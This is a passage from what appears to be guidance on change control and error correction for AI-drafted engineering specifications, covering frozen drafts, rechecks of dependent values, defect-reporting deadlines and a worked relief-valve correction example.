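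Appendix B sensibly requires design changes to go through controls comparable to those for the original design, and it normally requires the organizations that approved a document to approve changes to it as well. For an AI-drafted specification, that means freezing the text once the final checks begin. Anyone who wants a change after that submits the clause, the old and new wording, the reason and the source.

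Comparing the registers from before and after an edit shows every item that changed. Each changed item goes through the checks for its level again, along with any value calculated from it and any clause that refers to it. If someone raises the valve's opening pressure from 9 to 9.5 bar, the wall thickness calculation and the test in clause 7.3 also need rechecking. The original approver then signs the new version.

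A person should type in late changes, because a language model may alter other values while making them. Spelling corrections can skip the full procedure only if the comparison shows that no checkable item changed and a person has read the edited sentences.

### Errors found after publication

Readers will find errors that the reviewers missed, so the specification should list where to report them. A named engineer should judge each reported error by its possible consequences, and should judge those that concern level 3 on the day the report arrives.

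US nuclear law is a guide to suitable deadlines for reporting defects. Under 10 CFR Part 21, a company must notify the regulator within two days after a responsible officer learns of a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard. A written report must follow within 30 days. The rule covers suppliers of safety-related design and analysis as well as equipment makers.

Standards bodies correct published documents more selectively. The ISO and IEC directives reserve corrections for errors that could lead to incorrect or unsafe use, and leave harmless misprints for the next revision. An agency can publish a correction to a federal rule, but changing a limit may require a new round of notice and comment unless the agency can show good cause to skip it. For urgent dangers, the organization needs a way to warn users before the formal correction is ready.

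Suppose a user reports that the published vessel standard sets the relief valve at 14 bar, while the valve calculation gives 12. The organization should confirm the correct value from the original calculation, then warn everyone who has the standard. The warning has to correct the text and tell owners of vessels already in use to take them out of service until they have reset the valves to 12 bar. Replacing the file on a website won't reach a technician with a printed copy, so the organization needs a list of users or a notice that distributors will pass on.

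The next step is to find out how far the error spread. The register shows which other values, such as the wall thickness, were calculated from the 14 bar figure. If the drafting tool took that figure from the wrong column, other values from the same table need checking, both in this standard and in any other document drafted from the same source. The organization can do this only if it has kept the register, source versions, prompts, model version and review records for as long as the specification is in use, so a seven-day retention period is much too short.

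The corrected clause goes through the level 3 checks like any late change, and the new edition should list the old value next to the new one so that users can see what to fix. The organization should also record which checks failed to catch the error and add it to the errors planted in the next draft.
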